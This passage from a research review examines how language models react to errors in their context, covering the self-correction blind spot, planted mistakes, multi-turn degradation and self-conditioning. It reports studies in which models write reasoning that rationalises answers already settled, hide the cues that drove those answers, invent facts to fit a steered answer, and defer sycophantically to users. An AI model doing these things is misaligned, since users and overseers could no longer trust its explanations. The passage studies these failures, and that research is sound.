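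R1 is a reasoning model, but reasoning training was not enough by itself. QwQ, another reasoning model, solved 66.4% of the GSM8K problems after an error in its own opening, but only 24.0% when the opening came from a different model. Silver and colleagues think QwQ's self-checking depends on a familiar writing style. The drop is roughly consistent with exposure bias, but most other models did about equally well with either opening.

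Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, got a very different result on the same problems. They altered one step in a solution, cut off everything after it, and let the model continue. For Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, only 3.9% of the errors planted in GSM8K solutions led to a wrong answer. In Silver and colleagues' experiment, the larger Gemma 2 27B had fallen from 90.8% correct to 12.1%. Jia and Mu used only problems that the model had already solved, and they placed their errors a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through the solution, but neither difference obviously explains so large a gap. Neither experiment therefore gives a general rate at which models follow their mistakes.

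Jia and Mu's comparisons between tasks are more informative. Gemma followed 22.3% of planted errors on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice knowledge questions, and 40.9% on the harder BIG-Bench Hard. Within MMLU, the rate ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in global facts. Jia and Mu attribute nearly all of this variation to how difficult the task is for the model. The type of error also seems to matter, since on multi-step arithmetic the model followed 64.5% of altered numbers but at most about 24% of misleading statements in words.

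When the model reached the right answer, it rarely mentioned the error planted in the GSM8K solution. It openly corrected 1.6% of the errors and passed over 94.5% without comment. The exact split is unreliable because it depended heavily on the instructions given to the model that classified the replies. However, two human readers agreed completely on which replies had followed the error to a wrong answer.

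An error in the first step may be especially damaging. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) slightly altered the conclusion of a correct solution and gave it to a reasoning model as its first step. Accuracy was substantially lower than with an unaltered first step. However, a complete but wrong conclusion is more persuasive than most opening steps, so the drop may be a different size in ordinary reasoning. The same study found that a model's first and last answers tend to be right or wrong together, but an easy problem would produce that pattern even if the first step had no influence. *Detection and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) examined a wrong solution from a small version of R1 and found that late steps drew on earlier wrong ones, and that the model had wrongly revised some correct steps.

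Planting an error can show whether it causes a wrong answer. If a model solves a problem without the error but fails with it, the problem's difficulty alone can't explain the failure. But planted errors can't show how a model treats its own mistakes, which may be harder for it to notice. A planted error often contradicts something still in the context, as the overtime rate did, and is one the model would have been unlikely to make. A model's own mistakes usually come from missing knowledge or a misread question, and the same weakness can keep it from noticing them afterwards. Silver and colleagues warn that the errors they planted may have been too easy to spot for this reason, and they suggest planting wrong continuations to which the model itself assigned a high probability.

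The experiment can also exaggerate the effect of the error if unfamiliar text disrupts the model, as it seems to have done with QwQ. The result also depends on who appears to have made the mistake, because models correct some errors more readily in a user's message than in their own reply.

### Whether the answer comes before the reasoning

Giving reasons for a statement that are not what produced it is rationalisation. GPT-4's factorisation of 9677 was a rationalisation of a word already on the page, but reasoning written before an answer can be one too. There are three cases to distinguish:

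- **The reasoning produces the answer.** The model tries the possible factors of 9677, finds none, and concludes that it is prime. With different working it would have reached a different answer.
- **The reasoning defends an answer already written.** The model writes "No" and then looks for a factor. The written word makes a false factorisation more likely.
- **The reasoning defends an answer settled internally.** Before writing anything, the model's activations already favour "not prime". It then writes out a calculation that appears to discover the factor 13.

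A reader can tell from the order of the text when a model is defending an answer it has already written, but a defence of an answer it settled on internally can look identical to a real calculation. If the model has settled on a wrong answer internally, deleting its first reply won't help much, because it is likely to settle on the same answer again.

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) used cues in the prompt to push models towards particular answers, and the models wrote justifications for those answers that did not mention the cues. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023) cut the models' written reasoning short or added mistakes to it, and found that larger models' final answers sometimes did not depend on that reasoning.

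More recently, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for the answer in the activations of five small models given four kinds of yes-or-no question. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, on the activations at the last token before the reasoning began. Given one case that would end in "yes" and one that would end in "no", the probe told them apart more than 90% of the time on most tasks. It did worst on logical deduction (69% to 88%), which was also where written reasoning improved accuracy most.

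A predictable answer isn't necessarily one the model has already settled on, because sound reasoning from the same question would often reach the same answer. Cox and colleagues therefore also replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis. The answer changed in at most 20% of cases for 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) similarly found that written reasoning left the answer unchanged mostly when the model's initial belief was strong.

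Even so, the written reasoning could override a model's early preference. When Cox and colleagues substituted reasoning that pointed to the opposite answer, every model changed its answer more than half the time on questions about anachronisms, although the models had little need for written reasoning to answer them.

The researchers also pushed the activations towards the wrong answer while the model was writing. In many cases the model invented facts to fit that answer, and in one example it wrote that the footballer Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Since the push continued while the model wrote its final answer, the experiment doesn't show that the model's preference before the reasoning caused that answer. In the one reasoning model they tried, the probe had some success, but the push seldom changed the answer.

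*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. It compared how well a probe and another model reading the text so far could predict the final answer at each point. On MMLU questions, which mostly test recall, the probe could often predict the answer from the start, long before the other model could tell it from the text. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, both began near chance and improved at similar rates for DeepSeek-R1, as they should if the reasoning is producing the answer. For GPT-OSS, the difference between easy and hard questions was smaller. Sudden realisations and changes of direction occurred almost only in responses where the probe showed a large shift in the model's preference, so at least some of these passages reflect real changes in which answer the model favours.

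A model can settle on its answer partway through its reasoning. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) stopped three reasoning models after each sentence of their reasoning and made them answer immediately. They left out problems that a model could solve without reasoning. In most of the remaining solutions, a single sentence took the model from uncertainty to its final answer. This sentence came after 13–23% of the reasoning in Gemma 4 26B and after 43–68% in gpt-oss-20b. The models often went on to question and recheck the answer, but this hardly changed the probability they gave it.

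Scalena and colleagues also tested gpt-oss-20b by changing a fifth of the numbers in the reasoning. The model kept its answer in 61% of runs when the changes came before the decisive sentence and in 95% when they came after it. The comparison favours the second condition, because the model still had the intact first part to rely on, while in the first condition the researchers had removed everything after the decisive sentence. When they changed half the numbers in the later part, the model kept its answer in only 72% of runs, so that part had some influence.

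Boppana and colleagues found that how early a model settles on an answer depends largely on the difficulty of the question, whereas Scalena and colleagues found that it depends more on the model family. Both groups agree that models often keep writing as though undecided after they have settled. A passage in which a model rechecks its work is therefore weak evidence that the check could have changed the answer.

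## Experiments that change who said it

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) puts each error in two places, because an error planted only in a model's reply can show whether the model follows it, but not whether the model would have corrected the same words from somebody else. In one version, the user's message contains both the question and a wrong answer, and the model replies in a new turn. In the other, the user asks only the question, the wrong answer is already in the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there.

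In Tsui's simplest example, the user asked for 1 + 1 and added "The answer is 3." The model replied that this was incorrect and that the answer was 2. When the same sentence appeared in the model's own turn, the model ended the turn without correcting it.

### The self-correction blind spot

Let p_user be the share of problems on which a model reaches the right answer after an error in the user's message, and p_own the share after the same error in the assistant's turn. Tsui's measure is

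blind spot = 1 − p_own / p_user

If a model recovers from 80 of 100 errors in users' messages but from only 20 of the same errors in its own turn, its blind spot is 1 − 20/80, or 75%. A blind spot of zero means that the location of the error makes no difference, and a negative value means that the model does better with errors in its own turn. Dividing by p_user, the recovery rate for errors in users' messages, adjusts for problems that the model can't solve wherever the error appears. But a model that recovers from four of the 100 errors in users' messages and one in its own turn also scores 75%, so a large blind spot can reflect a small difference in recovery rates.

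Tsui used three sets of errors:

- **SCLI5** has 286 trivial questions, such as which letter comes after A, with answers that are off by one or reversed.
- **GSM8K-SC** has 1,313 school word problems. GPT-4.1 inserted a mistake into each worked solution and carried it through to a wrong answer.
- **PRM800K-SC** has 448 harder mathematics problems, with mistakes that language models had actually made.

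The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 openly available models that answered without reasoning. The table gives the average share of problems these models answered correctly. The last column is for a variant in which Tsui added "Wait" after the error in the assistant's turn.

| Set of errors | Error in the user's message | Error in the assistant's turn | Assistant's turn, with "Wait" added |
|---|---|---|---|
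| SCLI5 | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| GSM8K-SC | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| PRM800K-SC | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

Tsui describes the blind spot as consistent across model families and sizes, but recovery rates varied widely between models. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout recovered from 97.6% of the errors in its own turn and Qwen3-32B from 0.4%. Nearly all the models had difficulty with the word problems, where eight of the fourteen recovered from fewer than 10% of the errors in their own turn and the best, Qwen2.5-72B, recovered from 58.0%.

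Outside mathematics, four of the models also had an average blind spot of 62.8% on logic puzzles and on a task that requires tracking objects as people swap them. In the object task, Qwen3-14B reached the right answer 99.6% of the time when the error was in the user's message and 9.6% of the time when it was in the model's own turn.

Tsui could test few commercial models because most don't accept a partly written assistant turn (prefill). The average blind spot was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Sonnet 4's gap was widest on the trivial questions, where it corrected nearly every error in a user's message but only 42.7% of those in its own turn. Newer Claude models don't accept prefill, so outside researchers can't repeat the test on them unchanged.

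### Why "Wait" helps

Tsui attributes the blind spot to the example replies that developers use in post-training, which seldom contain a mistake followed by a correction. As evidence, Tsui counted words and phrases that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait", "However" and "Hold on". In five collections of ordinary replies, at least half the examples contained none of these, and about 95% contained no more than one. In two large collections of output from reasoning models, the median example contained 30 in one and 170 in the other.

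The comparison is rough because reasoning traces are much longer than ordinary replies and would contain more of these words in any case. The median was also zero in s1K-1.1, a smaller collection that includes reasoning too. But the models' own replies had a similar pattern on GSM8K-SC, where they used almost three times as many correction words after an error in a user's message as after one in their own turn.

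Adding "Wait" reduced the blind spot by an average of 89.3%, from 64.5% to about 7%. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. The models could therefore fix most of these errors but didn't start doing so unprompted. In ordinary writing, "Wait" straight after a statement usually means that something is wrong with it, so adding the word gives the model a hint that there is an error. Every answer in the test was wrong, so the result doesn't show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct answer.

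Tsui then trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 reasoning traces that contained corrections, and its blind spot fell by 76.0%. On GSM8K-SC, its success rate after errors in its own turn rose from 1.9% to 36.3%. Its success rate after errors in users' messages fell from 65.2% to 55.6%, which also makes the blind spot smaller, but most of the reduction came from the model succeeding more often after its own errors. Over 98% of the traces were unrelated to mathematics, so the model probably learned a general habit of correction rather than more mathematics.

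Reasoning models had a small blind spot, and in some cases a negative one. Qwen3-32B can run with its reasoning on or off. Averaged over the three sets, it recovered from 4.5% of the errors in its own turn with reasoning off, 79.3% with reasoning off and "Wait" added, and 89.4% with reasoning on. The model's weights were the same each time, so the difference came from the text in the context and the working that followed.

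In *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, Petrova and Vejsiu (2026) look for a mathematical cause in token-by-token generation rather than in the training data. Any such account has to explain why reasoning models, which also generate one token at a time, hardly have a blind spot.

Tsui also looked for the difference between the two roles in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Tsui averaged the activations at the end of errors in the assistant's turn, then subtracted the average for the same errors in a user's message. The result is a direction, a pattern that an experimenter can add to the activations or remove from them. Removing some of it at one layer while the model processed an error in its own turn raised Llama's success on GSM8K-SC from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a change of the same size in a random direction had no effect. When Tsui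 removed more of the direction, Llama occasionally wrote the marker that opens a new assistant turn before it corrected the error, as though it were replying to a user.

The direction transferred between the three sets of errors, so it isn't specific to one kind of question. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (Jeong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also found a direction for the user's role, by comparing activations when a model represented the same dialogue from each side. But the role can't fully explain Tsui's results, because adding "Wait" hardly moved the activations along Tsui's direction but helped more than changing them directly.

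### Role, position and the model's real mistakes

Tsui's two versions differ in turn position as well as speaker. After an error in a user's message, a new assistant turn opens and the model has to write a reply. After a complete answer in its own turn, the model can stop, which is usually the most natural continuation. Part of the blind spot may therefore come from the model stopping rather than failing to detect the error, and "Wait" makes stopping much less natural. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate role from turn position, and so limits the claims to conversational role rather than authorship.

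The position of a wrong answer can greatly affect how much it influences a model. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) moved a wrong answer from the end of a worked solution to a heading before the question, and the model then largely ignored it. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) placed the same misleading advice at different points in a single model's context. A bare wrong answer did the most harm immediately before the model's reply, whereas a wrong answer with reasons did the most harm before the question. Moving the advice from the end of the developer's instructions to the start of the user's message, which changes its source but hardly its position, changed the error rate by only a few percentage points. That comparison didn't involve the assistant's turn, so it can't show how much of Tsui's result is due to position.

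The role label may still have a large effect of its own. Chen, Su and Chiang (2026) report that changing the label raised the rate at which models explicitly corrected an error by 23 to 93 percentage points, and they attribute the failure to self-correct to the chat template. A memory tag worked best for mathematics, and an ordinary user message worked best for logical deduction. Some of their tests used only 30 problems. The rate of explicit correction also doesn't measure accuracy, since Jia and Mu found that models often recover from a planted error without mentioning it.

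A more serious limit is that changing the speaker may do little to help models correct their own mistakes. Tsui took errors that three small models had made and left uncorrected, and showed each model its own errors in a user's message. The models corrected only 4.3–10.8% of them, depending on the model and the type of problem. Leaving out the hardest competition problems raised the range for one of the two problem sources from 6.1–9.9% to 10.5–12.5%.

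Tsui calls these figures a lower bound on the share of errors that a model has the knowledge to catch. The remaining errors may come from missing knowledge, which changing the speaker wouldn't fix. The 64.5% average therefore applies to planted errors and doesn't estimate how often a chat model would correct its own mistakes if they appeared in someone else's message.

GPT-4 did far better when Zhang and colleagues questioned it about its own false claims, but they asked about one claim at a time. Tsui gave models a complete wrong solution, and they had to reach the right final answer. Stronger models won't necessarily do better at this, because their remaining mistakes may be harder to find. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) proposes that they make "deeper" errors that are more resistant to correction.

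Some evidence also suggests that models are not strongly attached to their own earlier text. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, had four models revise text that the models had really written, and found little or no preference for it. The task was to follow instructions whose fulfilment can be checked, so the result may not apply when a user disputes a factual claim.

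### Hiding the model's first answer

Researchers can remove a model's earlier answer from the transcript, whereas they can't erase a person's memory of a choice. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, used this to measure how the answer's presence affects the final choice. They asked a model to choose between two latitudes for a city and recorded the probability it gave to each. A second message then offered advice, supposedly from another language model with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%, and asked for a final choice. The adviser didn't exist, so the researchers could make its advice agree or disagree with the first answer, or leave the advice blank. In half the cases the model's first answer remained in the context, and in the other half "xx" replaced it.

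Most of the results are for Gemma 3 12B. It changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when the first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. When the advice disagreed with the first answer, the rates were 85.0% and 39.2%, respectively. Without advice, the model never changed a visible answer, and the averages imply that it changed a hidden one about 12% of the time, partly because it sampled its answers at random.

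Seeing the first answer also raised the model's confidence in it by 21 percentage points on average. This increase is hard to justify because the answer contained no facts about the city. When the model received no advice, its confidence was almost perfectly calibrated if the answer was hidden and too high if it was visible.

Kumaran and colleagues ruled out two simple explanations. The first is that the model merely copies the visible answer, which would make it copy wrong answers even to very easy questions. They asked which of two numbers was even and always displayed the wrong choice as the model's first answer. The model changed it 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when its actual first answer was visible. The second is that text in the context outweighs facts the model has to recall from training. The effect was about as strong when the model had no facts to recall, because the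 cities were invented and the context listed all their latitudes.

The source of the answer made a large difference. When the researchers told the model that the first answer came from another language model of similar size, hiding that answer made no significant difference: the model changed its answer in 33.2% of cases when the first answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. This doesn't fit a predictor that treats every earlier statement as evidence, because such a predictor should give another model's answer some weight too. Kumaran and colleagues attribute the effect to a drive for self-consistency, which describes the pattern well but doesn't explain how training produced it.

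*Position Matters More Than Channel* seems to contradict this result. When the context contained a correct worked answer, the model was less likely to follow a wrong note that came after it, whether the answer appeared as the model's own previous turn or as another participant's solution. The type of answer may explain the difference. A model can reuse the steps in a worked solution no matter who wrote them, whereas the reliability of a bare letter "b" depends entirely on its author. To test this, an experiment would need to vary both how much working the answer shows and who supposedly wrote it.

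Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o and the early reasoning model o1-preview also kept their first answer more often when it was visible. *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* (Zhuang et al., 2025) found a similar preference for earlier choices. This preference varied greatly with the wording of the prompt and grew when the models perceived that they were in control.

### When the user and the assistant disagree

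In the experiments so far, the model had some knowledge it could use to judge the answer. *User-Assistant Bias in LLMs* (Pan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) instead uses statements that are neither true nor false. In one set of conversations, the user and the assistant take turns giving different values to the same symbol. For example, the user writes "x = 12" and the assistant writes "x = 47". In another set, the user and the assistant give different colours to the same object. The user finally asks for the value or colour. The last assignment comes from the user in half the conversations and from the assistant in the other half, so a model that always chooses the latest one will appear neutral.

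If N_user is the number of replies that match the user's version and N_assistant the number that match the assistant's, the bias is

(N_user − N_assistant) / (N_user + N_assistant)

The score ranges from −1, when the model always follows the assistant's earlier turns, to +1, when it always follows the user. A score of +0.8 means the model chose the user's version nine times out of ten.

Pan and colleagues tested 52 models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 clearly favoured the user, with scores close to +0.8, and so did most of the Claude 3 models. The Claude 4 and GPT-5 models had little or no bias, and the DeepSeek, Google and xAI models showed no clear preference. Among the openly available models, base models were close to neutral, ordinary chat models favoured the user, and reasoning models had only a very weak bias. In their written reasoning for a sample of 200 replies, two reasoning models mostly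 treated the task as finding the latest value, regardless of who had given it.

The researchers also trained two chat models on different kinds of data. Human preference data increased the bias towards the user, and reasoning examples reduced it. A few hundred steps of training aimed at the bias could either increase or reduce it, and the change carried over to debates about philosophy and policy.

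Models therefore don't seem to have a general preference for text in the assistant's turn, so we need a more specific explanation of why they defend earlier mistakes. But following the user may be sensible in this test. A user who writes "x = 12" is setting the value of x, and a chat model should normally accept that. It doesn't have the same reason to accept a user's claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia, because the user doesn't decide which city is the capital.

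### False premises in the user's questions

A user's message can mislead a model before the model has answered anything. "Why did Australia move its capital to Sydney?" assumes a false claim, and a model that gives reasons for the move has accepted it. Yielding to pressure is a different failure, in which the user objects to an answer the model has already given and the model changes it without good reason. The model has to notice a false premise on its own, whereas an objection makes the disagreement explicit and the model has to judge whether the objection is sound. A model could be good at one and bad at the other, so tests of false premises are weak evidence of how it responds to objections.

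*MultiHoax* (2025) reports that recent models easily handle older test questions with simple false premises, and instead uses questions in which the model has to connect several facts to detect the false premise. *Judge Before Answer* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested models that interpret images as well as text on thirteen types of false premise and found that they still had difficulty. Training the models to recognise false premises improved their results significantly.

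According to *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026), earlier work on health questions found that models agreed with false claims more often when the question presupposed them more strongly. A reasoning model can examine the premise before it answers, but the premise stays in the context and can shape the reasoning.

A premise can also be an interpretation rather than a fact. *Verifiable Social Reasoning for LLM Assistants* (2026) had models judge social situations from a user's account, and varied the user's slant while keeping the events the same. Every model did worse with slanted accounts. In one example, a colleague wants to learn from the user and align with the user's strategy, and the user presents this as suspicious. The model agreed and called the colleague's deference "a classic ingratiation tactic". People also did worse with slanted accounts, with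 a drop of 3.6 points in the majority answer, so not all of the decline is specific to language models.

Comparing a biased message with no message can exaggerate the effect of the bias, because any user message changes the context. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2026) therefore adds a neutral user message as a control.

Most premises in users' questions are true, so a model that challenged them all would be tiresome and often wrong. According to the subtitle of *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026), weak checking of presuppositions lowers performance on general questions. A test of only false premises can't detect this drop in performance, because a model that always objects would score well.

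### Holding firm in one test and giving way in another

The same model can hold on to its own answer and also give too much weight to an objection. Kumaran and colleagues compared Gemma's changes in confidence with those that Bayes' rule would require. Suppose the model is 80% confident in answer b, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time chooses a. The probability of b should then be

0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63

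which is a fall of 17 percentage points. When its first answer was hidden, Gemma's confidence fell on average 2.58 times as far as it should have after opposing advice. In this example it would fall by 43 points to 37%, and the model would switch to a.

When the answer was visible, the corresponding factor was 2.0, which gives a fall of 34 points, but seeing the answer added about 21 points. The model would therefore end at 67% and keep b. This example applies average effects to a single invented case, so it only illustrates how a model can overreact to criticism and still appear stubborn because its own answer is in the context.

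Gemma gave weight even to advice from an adviser with 50% accuracy, which is no better than a coin toss on a question with two options. When the first answer was hidden and such an adviser disagreed with it, Gemma usually switched if its initial confidence was below 77%. Advice that agreed with the first answer had almost exactly the effect it should have had, so the model wasn't simply following whatever it read.

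Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may make models too deferential to opposing advice. Pan and colleagues' experiments offer some support, since training on preference data made models favour the user's version. But the models in those experiments had no knowledge of their own to compare with the user's version.

Tests also differ in how much material the user and the model each supply. Pan and colleagues point out that studies of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users, usually put nearly all the extra information in the user's message. Studies of stubbornness often pair a long solution by the model with a short comment from the user. A model that followed whichever side gave more evidence would look compliant in the first kind of study and stubborn in the second. In *Position Matters More Than Channel*, a note giving only the correct answer fixed 80%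 of wrong answers, but only 23% when the context already contained the model's wrong worked answer.

In Tsui's experiment, nobody objects to the error in the assistant's turn, so the model has to start the correction itself. When a user says an answer is wrong, the user starts it instead. If the model has called Sydney the capital of Australia and the user asks for museums in the capital, the model may well list museums in Sydney. If the user instead insists that the capital is Melbourne, the same model may apologise and agree. It can write either reply without working out what the capital is, so a model that agrees with the user has not necessarily checked its answer.

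## Experiments that edit the conversation history

Kumaran and colleagues hid a single answer from the model. Researchers can similarly test the influence of all the model's replies in a long conversation by changing what the replies say, keeping the user's messages, and letting the model continue. Researchers have run some of these experiments to try to explain why models do much worse when a user gives an instruction bit by bit instead of all at once.

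### Instructions revealed in pieces

In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) split instructions from existing tests into short pieces. GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. In one school mathematics problem, Josh buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs, which increase its value by 150%. In the split version, the user first says only that their friend Josh sold his home and asks how much profit he made. The user then gives the price, the repairs and the increase in value in separate messages. The five other tasks were writing Python functions, database queries, commands for other software, descriptions of tables, and summaries of documents.

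On average, the 15 models scored 39% lower when the instruction was split across several messages than when the first message contained all of it, so a model that would have scored 90 scored about 55. Putting all the pieces into one message as a list lowered scores by only about 5%, so the rewording can't explain much of the drop. The scoring favoured the split version, because a model got credit for its best attempt at any point in the conversation. Scores fell about as much for strong models from early 2025, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, as for small ones, and the reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 had similar drops.

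The results also became less predictable. Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times and compared a model's better runs (the 90th percentile) with its worse ones (the 10th). The better runs scored 16% lower than with the complete instruction, but the gap between better and worse runs more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100, so a model could complete a task in one run and fail it in the next. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the gap was still about 30 points when they set the temperature of both the model and the simulated user to zero, which removes nearly all sampling randomness. Small differences early in a conversation seem to persist to the end.

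Laban and colleagues think early guesses are one reason. The models often wrote a complete answer before they had the information they needed, then adapted that answer instead of starting again. In the programming and mathematics tasks, conversations scored 30.9 on average when the first attempt came in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. The attempts also grew longer over a conversation. Even the correct programs were 27% longer than correct programs written from a complete instruction, which suggests that they kept parts of earlier attempts. But the timing of the first attempt was not randomized. A model may guess early on the problems it understands least, and it would do badly on those whenever it guessed.

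A variant of the experiment gives stronger evidence. After the last piece, the simulated user told the model that its earlier solutions were wrong, listed all the requirements again, and asked for another attempt. On four of the tasks, this raised GPT-4o's score from 59.1 to 76.6, compared with 90.9 when a new conversation started with a list of the same pieces. For GPT-4o-mini, the three scores were 50.4, 66.5 and 84.4. Restating the full request therefore recovered only about half of the loss, even with an extra attempt. The rest of the loss must have come from something already in the context, unless telling the models that their earlier solutions were wrong caused it. The context contained both the user's scattered messages and the model's own attempts, so this comparison can't show which of them mattered.

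### Misreading the user

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute the fall to misread intent more than to the model's unreliability. They argue that people say less than they mean, and that a model fills the gaps with what a typical user would want. On this account, an early guess is sensible because training rewards helpful answers over endless questions. But if the user's next message adds a detail without mentioning the guess, the model may take this as approval when the user just hasn't bothered to object.

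Liu and colleagues write the model's task as

p(reply | conversation) = Σ p(reply | intent) · p(intent | conversation)

where the sum runs over everything the user might want. This has the same form as the formula for a hidden author, with the user's intention in the author's place. Liu and colleagues think that models remain good at the first factor, which is carrying out a known request, and fail at the second, which is working out what the request is. In their view a larger model would not help, because the user has left out information that no amount of computation can recover.

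That last step doesn't fit the experiment it is meant to explain. By the final turn of Laban and colleagues' conversations, the user has given all the information, and the models could solve most of the tasks when they received the same information in a single message. The user's intention may be hard to infer from the conversation, but no information is missing. Liu and colleagues also say that scores in Laban and colleagues' results fell by a constant 60% or so across models. The models instead kept about 60% of their scores, though this share was similar for large and small models.

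Liu and colleagues tested their account with a mediator, a second model that read the conversation and wrote out a complete request. The assistant then answered it. The table gives average scores on the four tasks with a definite right answer.

| Model | Complete instruction | Instruction in pieces | In pieces, with a mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
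| DeepSeek V3.2, with thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |

(GPT-5.2's scores on the separate tasks average about 91, not 92.7, but this hardly affects the comparison.)

The mediator helped all three models, but we would expect this under either explanation, because the assistant received only the rewritten request, without its own earlier replies or the user's fragments. One rule that Liu and colleagues' system produced for the mediator was to take details only from the user, "ignoring AI responses and speculative examples".

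An experiment could separate the two explanations by changing one part of the conversation at a time. One version would add the complete request to the end of the conversation and keep the model's replies. If misreading the user is the whole problem, this should restore nearly all of the lost score. The other version would keep the user's fragments and remove the content of the model's replies. If the model's reliance on its own guesses is the whole problem, that should restore the score. Laban and colleagues came close to the first test when they repeated the list of requirements, which recovered about half of the lost score. Both explanations may be partly right, since a guess can begin as a misreading and then persist because the model treats its own text as given.

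### A running total with planted errors

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, used a task that is hard to misread. The context begins with a list of common five-letter words, each assigned a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn the user gives one word, and the model looks up its number and replies with the running total. If "apple" is 12, "chair" is −5 and "plant" is 30, the correct replies are 12, 7 and 37. The task needs no outside knowledge or planning, and in the main experiment the models replied with only the total.

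Even a model that never reacts to its own mistakes will eventually fail at a long task. Suppose it gets each step right with probability p, whatever happened before, and never repairs an error. The probability of t correct steps in a row is then pᵗ. Setting this equal to a chosen success rate s gives the number of steps H that the model can complete with that rate of success:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

With p = 0.99 and s = 0.5, H is −0.693 / −0.01005, or about 69 steps. Raising p to 0.999 increases H to about 693, so a gain of less than one percentage point in per-step accuracy lets a model complete a task ten times as long. Evidence that one error leads to another has to come from a change in the accuracy of single steps, because the formula shows that long tasks can fail even when the error rate is constant.

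Sinha and colleagues found that the accuracy of individual turns did fall steadily as the conversation went on. They counted a turn as correct if the model had properly added the new number to its previous total, whether or not that total was right. Without this rule, a single mistake would have made all the later turns wrong too. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step, yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns more than half the time. If its accuracy had been constant, it would have been at most 95.5% per step.

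Accuracy might fall because the context keeps getting longer or because it contains more and more errors. To separate these possible causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's replies with invented ones in the same format, chose what share of them would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

When all the invented replies were correct, only the length of the context could reduce accuracy. Smaller models were less accurate than at the first turn, but three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and a large Qwen3) were nearly perfect. As the share of wrong replies rose, accuracy at turn 100 fell, even in the three largest models. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of a model's own apparent mistakes self-conditioning. According to a caption in the paper, larger models self-condition more, which would agree with what Chakrabarti found in long factual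 answers. The proposed reason is that larger models are better at continuing any pattern in the context, including a pattern of errors.

This result fits the hidden-author account better than exposure bias. The model hadn't written any of the invented replies, yet the damage depended on whether they were wrong. But the experiment doesn't show how much of the decline in ordinary conversations comes from self-conditioning, since length also contributes, at least in the smaller models.

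The models copied the format of earlier turns as well as the errors. In one variant, Sinha and colleagues had ordinary models write out their working at each turn but removed it from the earlier turns, and the models stopped writing it altogether.

Qwen3 models with thinking enabled did not self-condition. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier reply was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Training with rewards may direct a model toward completing the task instead of continuing the text. The models' earlier thinking is also absent from the context, which may lead them to work on each turn more independently. The researchers read the models' reasoning and found that it did not refer back to earlier answers. A model that doesn't use its previous totals would have to add up the numbers again from the user's messages, which contained no errors.

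If the rewards explain the result, it should also hold for models that keep their earlier reasoning in the context, as several companies' models began to do in 2026, but if the missing reasoning explains it, the effect could return in those models. Sinha and colleagues offer indirect support for the missing-reasoning explanation. They let an ordinary model, Gemma 3 12B, see only its most recent turns, and it kept going for longer as they reduced the number of turns. This shows that removing old replies helps, but not that removing old reasoning does. It also works only because the latest total is all the model needs from the past.

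By contrast, the reasoning models that Laban and colleagues tested lost as much performance as the others. The two tasks differ in how useful the earlier replies appear to be. A model can recalculate a running total from the words, but a user who adds a requirement to a half-finished program normally wants the model to revise the existing draft. A model that does what the user seems to want may therefore carry over a wrong assumption from that draft.

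Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in more realistic work by reading notes on failed attempts by AI agents, models that carry out tasks through a series of actions. They judged that about 20% of the failures in GAIA, a test for general assistants, resembled self-conditioning, as did 33% in a shopping simulation and 48% in a simulated household. In one case, an agent kept rewording the same search and paging through irrelevant results. The percentages depend on how the researchers interpreted the notes, and nobody edited the histories to see whether the agents would then have succeeded. An agent may also repeat a failed action because it cannot generate a better one.

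### Replacing earlier replies with "Acknowledged"

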